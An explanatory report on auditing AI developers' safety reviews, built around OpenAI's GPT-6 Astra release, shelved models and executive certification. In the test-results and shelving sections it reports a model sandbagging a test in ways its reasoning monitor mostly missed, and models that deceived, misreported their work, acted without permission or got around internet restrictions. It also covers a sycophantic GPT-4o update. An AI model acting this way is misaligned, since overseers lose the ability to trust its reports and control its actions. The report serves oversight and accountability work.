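Four of these five main cases concern OpenAI's models, though Microsoft ran the test in India. This doesn't show that OpenAI follows its rules less often than other developers, because outsiders may have learned more about what happened there. OpenAI's directors fired its CEO in 2023, many of its safety staff left, and former insiders testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Meta's messages became public because a state sued the company. A developer with no public quarrel or lawsuit could have skipped reviews for years without anyone outside noticing.

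Many of the witnesses also have interests of their own. Toner sat on the board that fired Altman, and Murati now runs another AI company. But some have spoken against their own financial interest. Fortune (2025) reported on twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to file a brief in Musk's case. One of them, Markov, said a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares and he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

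An auditor could check many of the witnesses' accounts against what they said at the time. Courthouse News reports that former directors and an employee testified that they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes while the company was restructuring. If they raised those concerns by email, the emails will show whether their complaints have changed since.

The written record may be less complete than an auditor would hope. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview about the New Yorker investigation, Farrow said that people inside the company felt that things had been covered up or "deliberately not documented". If they are right, an auditor who reads only minutes and approval forms will find few problems at the companies with the most to hide.

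## GPT-6 Astra traced from the public record

The skipped and rushed reviews became public mostly through leaks and lawsuits. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is easier to trace because the company published several dated accounts while it was still deciding. But nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. An outsider can establish when the company made each announcement, but has to trust its account of most of what happened in between.

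### The rules for a Critical model

The criteria come from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. An auditor should take them from the document itself, because summaries can be out of date. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, lists harmful persuasion among the framework's risk areas, although OpenAI removed it in version 2.

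A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In version 2, OpenAI sets out what should then happen:

- **Halt.** OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.
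- **Safeguards during development.** These must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.
- **Measurement.** Each safeguard needs a method for measuring how well it works and a threshold it should reach.
- **Decision.** The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the CEO or a delegate decides.
- **Disclosure.** For a major deployment, OpenAI publishes its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for deploying.
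- **Update.** OpenAI expects to revise the framework before any of its models becomes Critical.

The update is only an expectation, so OpenAI breaks no rule by missing it. The halt is mandatory, but it ends once OpenAI has "specified" a standard, which may be well before the safeguards are working. OpenAI does not have to publish that standard. Version 2 describes safeguards and security controls only for High models, so outsiders had no Critical standard to compare Astra with. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already complained that version 2 set no required level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

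It is also unclear when the halt begins. The clause applies to a model that has reached the Critical level. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach that level, version 2 requires additional safeguards during development but not a halt.

### From the first warning to the launch

OpenAI took less than four weeks to get from its first public warning to the launch.

- **7 August 2026.** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.
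- **18 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported that the rewriting was already under way.
- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.
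- **1 September.** In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September.** OpenAI began the rollout and published a system card.

Development slowed in August but did not stop. On 18 August, some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff would not be able to proceed with those jobs for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

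OpenAI said the two-week pause followed a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The pause is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was applying the halt clause. OpenAI has not published the pause's start and end dates. An auditor would get them from the training logs and compare each run's stops and restarts with the date that run met the new requirements.

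### Which version applied

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to have been in force throughout, because OpenAI had announced a rewrite but apparently not published it before the launch. OpenAI's 1 September post links the words "Preparedness Framework" to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2. The link could be out of date, but the post's definition of Critical also matches version 2 almost word for word.

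When a policy changes during a decision, the auditor should judge each part of the decision under the version in force at the time. If OpenAI had adopted a version 3 on 30 August, version 2 would still apply to the restart of training on 28 August, and version 3 would apply to the launch unless it exempted releases already under review. Reports that staff had written under version 2 would need checking against the new requirements. A draft that nobody has adopted, whether stricter or looser, does not affect whether a release complied.

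OpenAI changed its internal security requirements in August. The changed requirements count as internal procedure, so the auditor should test Astra's development against each one from the day it took effect.

It is harder to say whether the new requirements were the Critical standard that version 2 called for. OpenAI had left that standard to be written later, so writing it in August would have carried out the policy rather than amended it. Under version 2, amendments go to the Safety Advisory Group, but the policy doesn't require this step for a new Critical standard or specify where OpenAI must record one.

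The closest public equivalent is a passage in *Path to Astra* on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. OpenAI says these safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra for the most serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These aims are sensible, but without pass marks nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Astra met them. OpenAI published them four days after it restarted the large run, though a more detailed version may have existed internally before then.

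### Who recommended the release and who approved it

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes only that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on launch day, doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group either. The best evidence is one sentence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says that an internal Safeguards Report informed both the group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch.

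OpenAI therefore claims that the normal sequence took place, and nothing public contradicts it. But the sentence leaves out when the group made its recommendation, whether it set conditions, whether anyone dissented, and whether the CEO or a delegate made the decision. It also covers only the public launch, and OpenAI has not said who authorised the restart of training on 28 August.

OpenAI revised the system card three times in September. The change log lists no edits to the section on safeguards, so the sentence was probably there on launch day. The edits to other sections included two on 9 September, when OpenAI removed a chart comparing models and added a fuller account of the limits of its alignment tests, which measure whether the model stays within its instructions.

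An auditor would also need to check the order of testing and approval. When OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September, it was also "performing a new wave of red-teaming", or tests that try to defeat them. The system card reports that searches for new attack techniques found further jailbreaks that made Astra help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws). OpenAI added countermeasures and continued to test them. Version 2 doesn't require all testing to end before a launch, and the group may have seen these results before it made its recommendation. An auditor would check whether the results appear in the version of the Safeguards Report that the group read.

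### What the test results add

The Critical rating seems well supported. OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used web browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also found a way to take control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

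The security company Irregular tested Astra separately and found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target in these tests, so one could dispute whether it meets the full definition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. But a rating that was too high would only have subjected Astra to stricter rules.

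A rating that was too low would matter more, and an auditor would look for one in biology, because a Critical rating there also requires a halt. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology after it scored below the Critical threshold on four tests. Three of the tests were new, and the company based their preliminary thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored well below some thresholds. For example, its best version scored 0.45 on a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter mammals' cells, where the threshold was 0.75. Version 2 requires OpenAI to set such thresholds in advance, so an auditor would check that they were set before the results.

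Astra might also hide what it can do. OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught, and a monitor that read the model's written reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this behaviour reliably. Because Astra was told to underperform, these results don't show that it did so on the biology tests.

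They do bear on the safeguards, though, since OpenAI relies partly on monitoring to contain Astra. Version 2 suggests that when a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards should still hold up. An auditor would want to see how the Safeguards Report dealt with this and whether whoever approved the launch knowingly accepted the remaining risk.

Without its outer layers of protection, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI has not published the score that Astra needed to pass. If the company set a threshold of 90% in July, for example, Astra passed, but a threshold chosen after seeing the score would not have tested the model.

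### The conditions of the release

OpenAI first released Astra to customers in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, and to a select group of others, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them through a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

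With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a sample attack that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Approval of the ordinary version therefore shouldn't count as approval of Daybreak Blue, and an auditor would look for a separate decision or a part of the Safeguards Report that covers it.

OpenAI's claims about monitoring are not fully consistent. In the *Safety overview*, OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's external tool use for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. In the system card, it makes an exception for the Chat Completions API, one of its developer interfaces, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. If customers can use tools there without reasoning, the claim to monitor all tool use is too broad. For some requests through another interface, the monitoring system can raise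 an alert but cannot automatically pause the model.

On 29 September OpenAI updated the card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents may create risks that a model answering one request at a time does not, so the auditor should trace dots as a separate release and check whether the existing Safeguards Report covers them.

### The required steps and the missing documents

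The table separates what outsiders can confirm from what OpenAI claims about events inside the company.

| Step under version 2 | What the public record shows | What OpenAI asserts | Internal document that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determine whether the model is Critical | OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September and published results on 3 September | It could not rule out the level on 7 August and later confirmed it | The Capabilities Report and the advisory group's dated finding |
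| Halt until a Critical standard exists | OpenAI published two general aims but no detailed standard | It paused work that missed its new requirements | The standard, with its author, approval and version history |
| Protect the model during development | Little that an outsider can check | It added isolation, encryption and monitoring before restarting the large run | The approval for the restart, and the logs of paused and resumed runs |
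| Measure each safeguard against a threshold | Scores without pass marks | The safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | The Safeguards Report and the dated thresholds |
| Obtain the advisory group's recommendation | One sentence in the system card | The Safeguards Report informed the recommendation | The recommendation itself, with any conditions and dissent |
| Decide on the release | No named approver and no time of approval | Leadership found the safeguards sufficient for the public launch | The signed approval, any delegation, and the log of the first outside access |
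| Publish results and reasons | A detailed system card on launch day, with later changes | It left out details that could help attackers | The full Safeguards Report, compared with the original card |
| Update the framework first (expected, not required) | No revised version before the launch | It would extend the framework | Drafts of the revision and the advisory group's comments |

### Whether the process worked

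One can read this record as evidence that the process worked. OpenAI's tests found a dangerous ability before the launch, and the company told the public the next day. It delayed its largest training run and introduced monitoring that, by its own estimate, added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitored. It also kept Astra's strongest cyber functions from most customers and published results that a company keen to sell its model might have left out. Nobody could have written a complete Critical standard in April 2025 for a model that did not yet exist, and version 2 allowed OpenAI to write one later. If the company had specified the standard by 7 August, the halt could have ended almost as soon as it began, and work that met the standard could properly have continued.

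The less favourable reading is that OpenAI replaced the rule during the decision. Version 2 of the framework required a halt to development if a model was rated Critical. By August, that rating required a pause only for work that did not meet requirements OpenAI was still writing, while it had a valuable model awaiting release. The company restarted its largest run four days before it named Astra Critical, and began the rollout two days after naming it. If OpenAI had revised the framework first, outsiders could have read the standard before hearing that Astra met it.

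The halt clause may have applied from 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, or only from 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed that level. Neither reading establishes a breach, because nothing public shows when OpenAI finished specifying the standard.

The favourable reading fits the wording of version 2 better, but the other reading identifies a serious weakness in the design, because people who write a standard after the model is finished will be tempted to write one it can pass. The version history of the August requirements would show whether that happened here. OpenAI held the model to a real standard if the requirements and pass marks were final before the testers had Astra's results, but if someone lowered a pass mark after a failed test, the standard served to justify the launch.

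## Whether reviews ever stop, delay or restrict a release

A release can have every signature in the right order even though the review made no difference. If OpenAI would have released Astra on the same day, to the same customers and with the same safeguards whatever its advisory group had written, the group's review had no effect on the release. To find out whether a developer's reviews matter, an auditor has to look at what happened to the releases reviewed, and why.

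### Four outcomes and their causes

A release that goes to review can end in one of four ways:

- **Blocked.** The version that the team submitted never goes out.
- **Delayed.** It goes out later than the team had planned, with or without fixes.
- **Released with conditions.** It goes out with limits or safeguards that the team had not planned, such as a smaller group of customers or a stronger filter.
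- **Passed unchanged.** It goes out on the planned day in the planned form.

All four are measured against the launch plan, so the auditor needs the plan as it stood before the review. If the team always meant to start with 50 customers, reviewers who "limit" the launch to 50 customers have changed nothing. If a release is both delayed and restricted, the auditor should record both.

The fact that a release was stopped, delayed or restricted doesn't show that the review was the cause. Launches slip because of bugs, a shortage of computing power or a rival's better product, and safety is a more flattering reason to give than any of these. An outside event can also stop work that no reviewer had questioned. OpenAI, for example, says it paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

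The auditor therefore has to ask what the company would have done if the reviewers had found nothing wrong. Dated documents can bring the auditor close to an answer. If engineers reported on Monday that the model could not run reliably before March, a safety objection on Thursday did not cause the delay to March. But a failed safety test probably did cause a cancellation if the servers were ready and the company dropped the launch the next day.

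### Models that developers held back

In July 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, about a week before it was due. He wrote that the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. He added that the weights "can't be pulled back" once released, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

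PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) notes that this was the model's second delay. Altman explained the first, in June, by saying that the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. An auditor who attributed both delays to safety review would overstate its effect.

The second delay is harder to judge. AINews observed that rivals such as Moonshot AI were releasing powerful open models at the time. A company whose model now looks weaker may want a few more weeks to improve it, but nothing public shows that this was OpenAI's motive. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late. According to its model card, staff trained the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as someone with the weights could do, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training,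 the model did not reach the High threshold.

That is the right kind of test for an irreversible release, but the public record doesn't show how much of the testing took place after the postponement. An auditor would check the test dates and compare the hashes of the July and August weights. If the hashes match, OpenAI did not use the delay to train a better model. If they differ, the auditor would need to find out whether the changes made the model safer or only more capable.

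On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* states that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. The article also reports that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

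*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

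The case that safety concerns caused the cancellation is fairly strong. The model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, an improvement that customers care about. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Jain described a choice between persistence and staying within bounds. The cancellation also came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, an awkward time to lose a new product.

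But there are other possible causes. OpenAI had just stopped training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. Mint reports that the agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, but the pause could still have made an October launch difficult. Altman had also publicly endorsed a slower pace of development that month, which would have made it embarrassing to launch a model with known safety problems. And a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a risk, so OpenAI might have held it back even without a safety review.

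OpenAI has not said publicly who decided to scrap Astra 6.1. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, or the model's own team may have given up before any formal review. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not make it. An auditor can find out whether anyone inside the company other than the CEO could have stopped the launch, but can't settle who should make such decisions.

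An auditor could count GPT-6.1 Astra as blocked, because that version was cancelled, or as delayed, because customers waiting for a better Astra got one later. OpenAI gives it as an example of holding a model back when it needs "more time", which sounds like a delay. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

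thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the replacement models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had held back version 6.1 partly for a similar fault. The problem may have been much milder in 6.2, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard between September and November. To find out which, an auditor would compare all three models' results on the same tests with the dated pass marks.

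Meta's example is much less well documented. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet. He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to show that companies could restrain themselves. The delay may well have happened, but without the planned release date, the failed test and the fix, an auditor could only record that the chief executive said it did.

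### Releases with conditions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards in the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force. The policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Anthropic said its tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it had not established that the model could. It added filters aimed at weapons questions and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

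The assessment seems to have affected which standard applied, because Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the weaker one. Anthropic also had no obvious commercial motive for choosing the stricter standard, since the filters it requires cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate scientists' requests.

But Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards for a long time, so they may already have been in the launch plan. In that case, the written policy led to the safeguards, and the final review only confirmed them. That is still a success for the policy, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a launch if reviewers found a problem in the last week. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by certain sophisticated insiders. An auditor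 should check whether Opus 4 would have met the older standard.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It said the model was too good at finding and exploiting such flaws for general release.

Anthropic stated in its system card that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The company's executives appear to have chosen it, and they deserve credit for that, but an auditor would have found nothing in the policy to prevent a general release. A restriction that depends on the executives' judgement may be dropped when the executives change or the company has a bad quarter. The auditor would also ask how much computing power Anthropic had that spring, because a company that can't serve millions of users has a commercial reason to start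 with a few.

### An update that went out despite misgivings

In 2024 OpenAI compressed the original safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week. In late April 2025 it released an update that made the model sycophantic. The updated version flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

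OpenAI reported on 2 May that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. The company launched anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The release passed review unchanged, and OpenAI withdrew it because of the reaction after launch. The withdrawal therefore shouldn't count as a success for the review, although OpenAI acted quickly. Approving the release was also not clearly an override, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the testers were expected to make a formal recommendation. They had noticed the problem, but the process gave their opinion no definite weight.

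OpenAI then announced several changes to how it launches models:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat deception, unreliability, hallucination (making things up) and personality problems as reasons to block.
- It would block on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when user trials looked good.
- It would add an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback before launch.
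- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and include sycophancy in its deployment tests.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The second change matters most because it directly addresses the mistake. Under the old practice, a worried tester effectively had to prove the danger with a test that didn't exist.

The best public sign that OpenAI meant to follow its new rule is its decision sixteen months later to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for deception, which is on its list of reasons to block a release. That decision was easier, though, because the model had done worse on measurable tests. A better test of the rule would be a model with excellent scores that two experienced testers disliked. OpenAI has not reported holding back such a model.

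### Cases that companies choose to tell

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the developers, who have good reasons to publicise a delay that makes them look careful and less reason to mention a reviewer who asked for a delay and didn't get one. Some blocked releases also go unreported, since customers don't notice when a team abandons a model it never announced. It is therefore impossible to tell from public cases how often reviews stop releases, and an estimate based on them could be too high or too low.

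Companies' explanations may be incomplete even when the block is genuine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends drug companies a letter when it refuses an application. In the BMJ in 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 of these letters with what the companies had told the public. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 they issued one that contained none of the FDA's reasons. An AI developer has even more freedom in describing its own internal decision, because the drug companies were describing the FDA's decision and its letters could contradict them.

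Outside evidence about OpenAI's reviews may improve. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. The work is only beginning, but it could show the quality of tests like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation is unproven, but it is a reason not to treat one shelved model as proof of how the company usually behaves.

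### The argument that a review which never blocks is not a real gate

Suppose an auditor gets behind the public cases and finds that a developer's safety committee has reviewed 20 releases and blocked none of them. A critic might argue as follows:

1. A gate is real only if it stops a release that has a serious safety problem.
2. Over 20 releases, at least one will have reached the committee with such a problem.
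3. The committee blocked none of the 20.
4. So it let at least one serious problem through, and it is not a real gate.

The first premise is reasonable if "stops" includes delaying a model until the team has fixed it. The third is documented in the register, though the critic should check what was recorded there as a block. If the committee postponed four launches and required stronger filters on three others, it stopped seven releases from going out as planned.

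The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. Teams know what the committee will ask, and they don't want to fail in front of senior colleagues and lose their launch date. They therefore run the tests early, fix what they find and submit the model when they expect it to pass. An engineer who sees a jailbreak work on Tuesday can strengthen the filter before Friday's meeting, and the committee then approves a model that is safer partly because the team expected a review. A strict review process could therefore have no record of ever blocking a release.

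There is some public evidence of early correction. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, Sol, resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier models, and it adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. thezvi thinks the change only partly solved the problem. A register of outcomes might list both models as passed. It is not public whether the engineers made the change because a review was coming or would have made it anyway.

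Even a committee that approves everything unread can say it has never blocked a release because its teams come well prepared. An auditor should accept this defence only if there are traces of the preparation, such as failed tests from before the meeting, fixes that followed them, and messages in which engineers worry about whether the model will pass. If the earliest draft looks just like the last and no test ever failed, either the team is extraordinarily good or nobody checked the work carefully.

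### How little a count of zero shows

Even without deterrence, 20 reviews without a block are too few to support the critic's conclusion. If the reviews are independent, a committee that blocks 13.9% of releases in the long run has about a 5% chance of blocking none of 20 (0.861^20). At 95% confidence, the true block rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. A committee that blocks one release in ten would block none of 20 about 12% of the time.

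More data would help, but 20 reviews would take six years at the rate Gomez and colleagues give, one major release every 110 days. By then the committee will have different members and a different policy, and it will be reviewing far more capable models, so the count will cover several different review processes.

Another problem with the block rate is that it counts all releases, when the relevant measure is how often the committee stops a release that has a serious problem. If none of the 20 releases had one, zero is the correct number of blocks. If an independent retest finds that three of them did, and the committee passed all three, those three cases are better evidence of how well the committee works than the other 17. A committee that catches such problems half the time would miss all three only about one time in eight.

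Drug approval shows how often a reviewer independent of the applicant can delay or withhold approval. In 2014 Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA published a study in JAMA of 302 applications for new kinds of drug that companies had submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved 151 of them, or half, at the first attempt. Another 71 won approval after the companies resubmitted them, with a median delay of 435 days. The other 80 had not won approval by the end of the study.

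If an AI developer's committee refused releases as often as the FDA refuses first attempts, the chance of it blocking none in 20 reviews would be about one in a million. The comparison also somewhat weakens the deterrence defence. Drug companies have strong reasons to prepare well, can discuss their plans with the agency beforehand and lose a great deal if they fail, yet half of them still failed the first time. This suggests that preparation doesn't normally eliminate refusals when the reviewer is demanding.

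It is reasonable to expect fewer refusals at an AI developer, though. Engineers can often change a filter and test it again in days, while a drug company can't quickly repeat a three-year trial. The FDA also judges whether a drug works, which a safety review of an AI model does not. It would be unfair to demand a 50% refusal rate from an AI safety committee, but if a committee has never refused a release, it is reasonable to ask for evidence that it has influenced releases in some other way, especially if the CEO appoints its members.

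### What to collect instead of a count

Gomez and colleagues recommend finding the decisions that a safety framework changed as well as those it stopped. To do this, an auditor needs records from before and during the review in addition to the final result.

| Measure | Sign that the review had influence | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn submissions | A team withdrew its model after a failed test or a reviewer's question | The team had already lost interest in the product |
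| Changes between drafts | The model, its safeguards or the launch plan changed after a comment | Only the wording of the report changed |
| Conditions and their closure | A condition restricted the launch, and someone showed that the team had met it | The condition repeated what the team already planned |
| Time allowed for review | Reviewers had the full results for several days, and the launch moved when they needed longer | The report sat unread in an inbox |

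Withdrawals are easy to miss because a team can take its model off the agenda before anyone records a decision. The auditor should start with the committee's calendar and the first request for a meeting, then find out what happened to each item. GPT-6.1 Astra might appear in OpenAI's records as a withdrawal, a formal block or not at all, depending on when its team gave up.

Changes between drafts are probably the most informative of the four, provided the auditor checks what changed. If a reviewer says that a filter is weak and the next draft calls it "appropriate for the use case", the wording has changed but the filter may not have. The auditor can check whether the product changed too by comparing the hash of the weights and the saved settings from before and after the comment. The auditor should also read the comments, because a team may have made a change for its own reasons before the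 reviewer asked for it.

A condition such as "continue to monitor for misuse" rarely restricts anything, since the company would have monitored the model anyway. "No access for new customers until the filter blocks 95 of 100 test jailbreaks" does restrict the launch, and somebody can check whether it was met. The share of conditions that the company met on time matters as much as the number it set, because teams will soon agree to any condition if they can leave it open for months.

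A short review period is the best early warning that a review won't affect the release. A committee that gets a 150-page report three hours before its meeting can't examine it, however independent and expert the members are. The auditor should measure how much time reviewers get and check what happened when they asked for more. If the developer has never moved a launch date for them, they will probably stop asking.

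Two invented developers, Northmere from the earlier trace and its competitor Calder, illustrate how these measures work together. Each has put 20 releases through review and blocked none. At Northmere, teams withdrew two submissions after questions from the committee and never resubmitted them. They strengthened the safeguards on seven others between the first draft and the last. Four more went out with real conditions, three of which Northmere met before launch, and the remaining seven passed unchanged. At Calder, reviewers typically had the final report for three hours, the drafts differ only in wording, and the only condition the committee set was to keep monitoring.

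Northmere's review clearly has influence, although the auditor still has to report the unmet condition. Calder's review probably has none, but a table of blocked releases would give both companies the same score.

People can game these measures once they know about them. A team might leave an obvious mistake in its first draft so that reviewers have something to correct, and a committee worried about its reputation might block a harmless update. Auditors should therefore never set a target for blocks or changes. They should ask whether reviewers found the problems that mattered, which they can partly check by having someone else retest a few approved models.

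With the board's agreement, an auditor could also test the committee directly by submitting a realistic but fictional release with one serious fault, such as a safeguards report that covers a different model from the one named on the launch form. A committee that notices the mismatch has shown that it reads its papers and is willing to object. If it approves the release, the committee will be embarrassed, but the board will have learned about the failure without a real model being involved. The auditor should do this rarely, because reviewers' time is scarce and they will resent being tricked. The auditor should also tell them the result the same day.

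## Personal certification by named executives

In a personal certification, a named executive signs a statement that particular facts about a release are true, and faces consequences if they are not. Auditors usually examine a release months after launch, but a company could use certification to check some of the same facts beforehand.

### Approving, accepting and certifying

A certificate contains statements that are true or false on the day someone signs it. Approving a release and accepting a residual risk are decisions, which can be foolish but not false. The CEO of the invented company Northmere approved the release of Heron when he emailed his permission. He would also have accepted a residual risk if he had added that he was willing to go ahead although some jailbreaks still worked.

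A certificate for Heron might read:

1. Every review that version 3 of our safety framework requires for this release has finished. The annex lists each review with its completion date.
2. The safeguards report covers the model file and settings that we are about to release. The file's hash starts with b209.
3. I have read the safety committee's full recommendation, and we have met each of its conditions.
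4. I know of no failed test or unanswered objection that the committee did not receive.

Only the fourth statement depends on what the signer knows, because nobody can vouch for every conversation in a company. The CEO could not truthfully have signed the other three on 11 June, when Heron's first outside users arrived. The safeguards report was unfinished and covered a different file, and he had read only one line of the committee's minutes. To check the second statement, he would have had to ask someone for two hashes. That would have taken a few minutes and exposed the mismatch, but he might have signed without asking.

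The executive should sign after the last review and before anyone outside the company gets access. A certificate signed a week early doesn't cover anything the engineers changed during that week.

"The model is safe" doesn't belong on the list, because testers can't try every way of misusing a model and people disagree about how much danger a "safe" model can pose. If a criminal later used Heron to shut down a hospital, nobody could easily say whether the statement had been false when the CEO signed it. He would risk being punished for bad luck, or else escape punishment by showing that he had sincerely believed the statement.

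The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering. It held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. OpenAI's statement that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient is an opinion of this kind. A statement that the required tests were finished on the released version is much easier to check, but it could be true even if the tests were too easy. A certificate therefore can't replace a good safety review, though it can support one.

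### What Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives sign

The best-known precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Sections 302 and 304 are in Title 15 of the US Code (Commerce and Trade), and section 906, which carries the criminal penalties, is in Title 18 (Crimes and Criminal Procedure).

| | Section 302 | Section 906 | Section 304 |
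|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The principal executive and financial officers | The chief executive and chief financial officer | The same two officers |
| What they sign | They have reviewed the report, know of no material untruth in it, and have designed and evaluated the company's internal controls | The report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances | Nothing; this section takes back pay |
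| State of mind | "Based on the officer's knowledge" limits the statements about accuracy, but not those about controls | The signer knew that the report did not comply; the higher penalty also requires wilfulness | The section requires misconduct, but does not specify whose |
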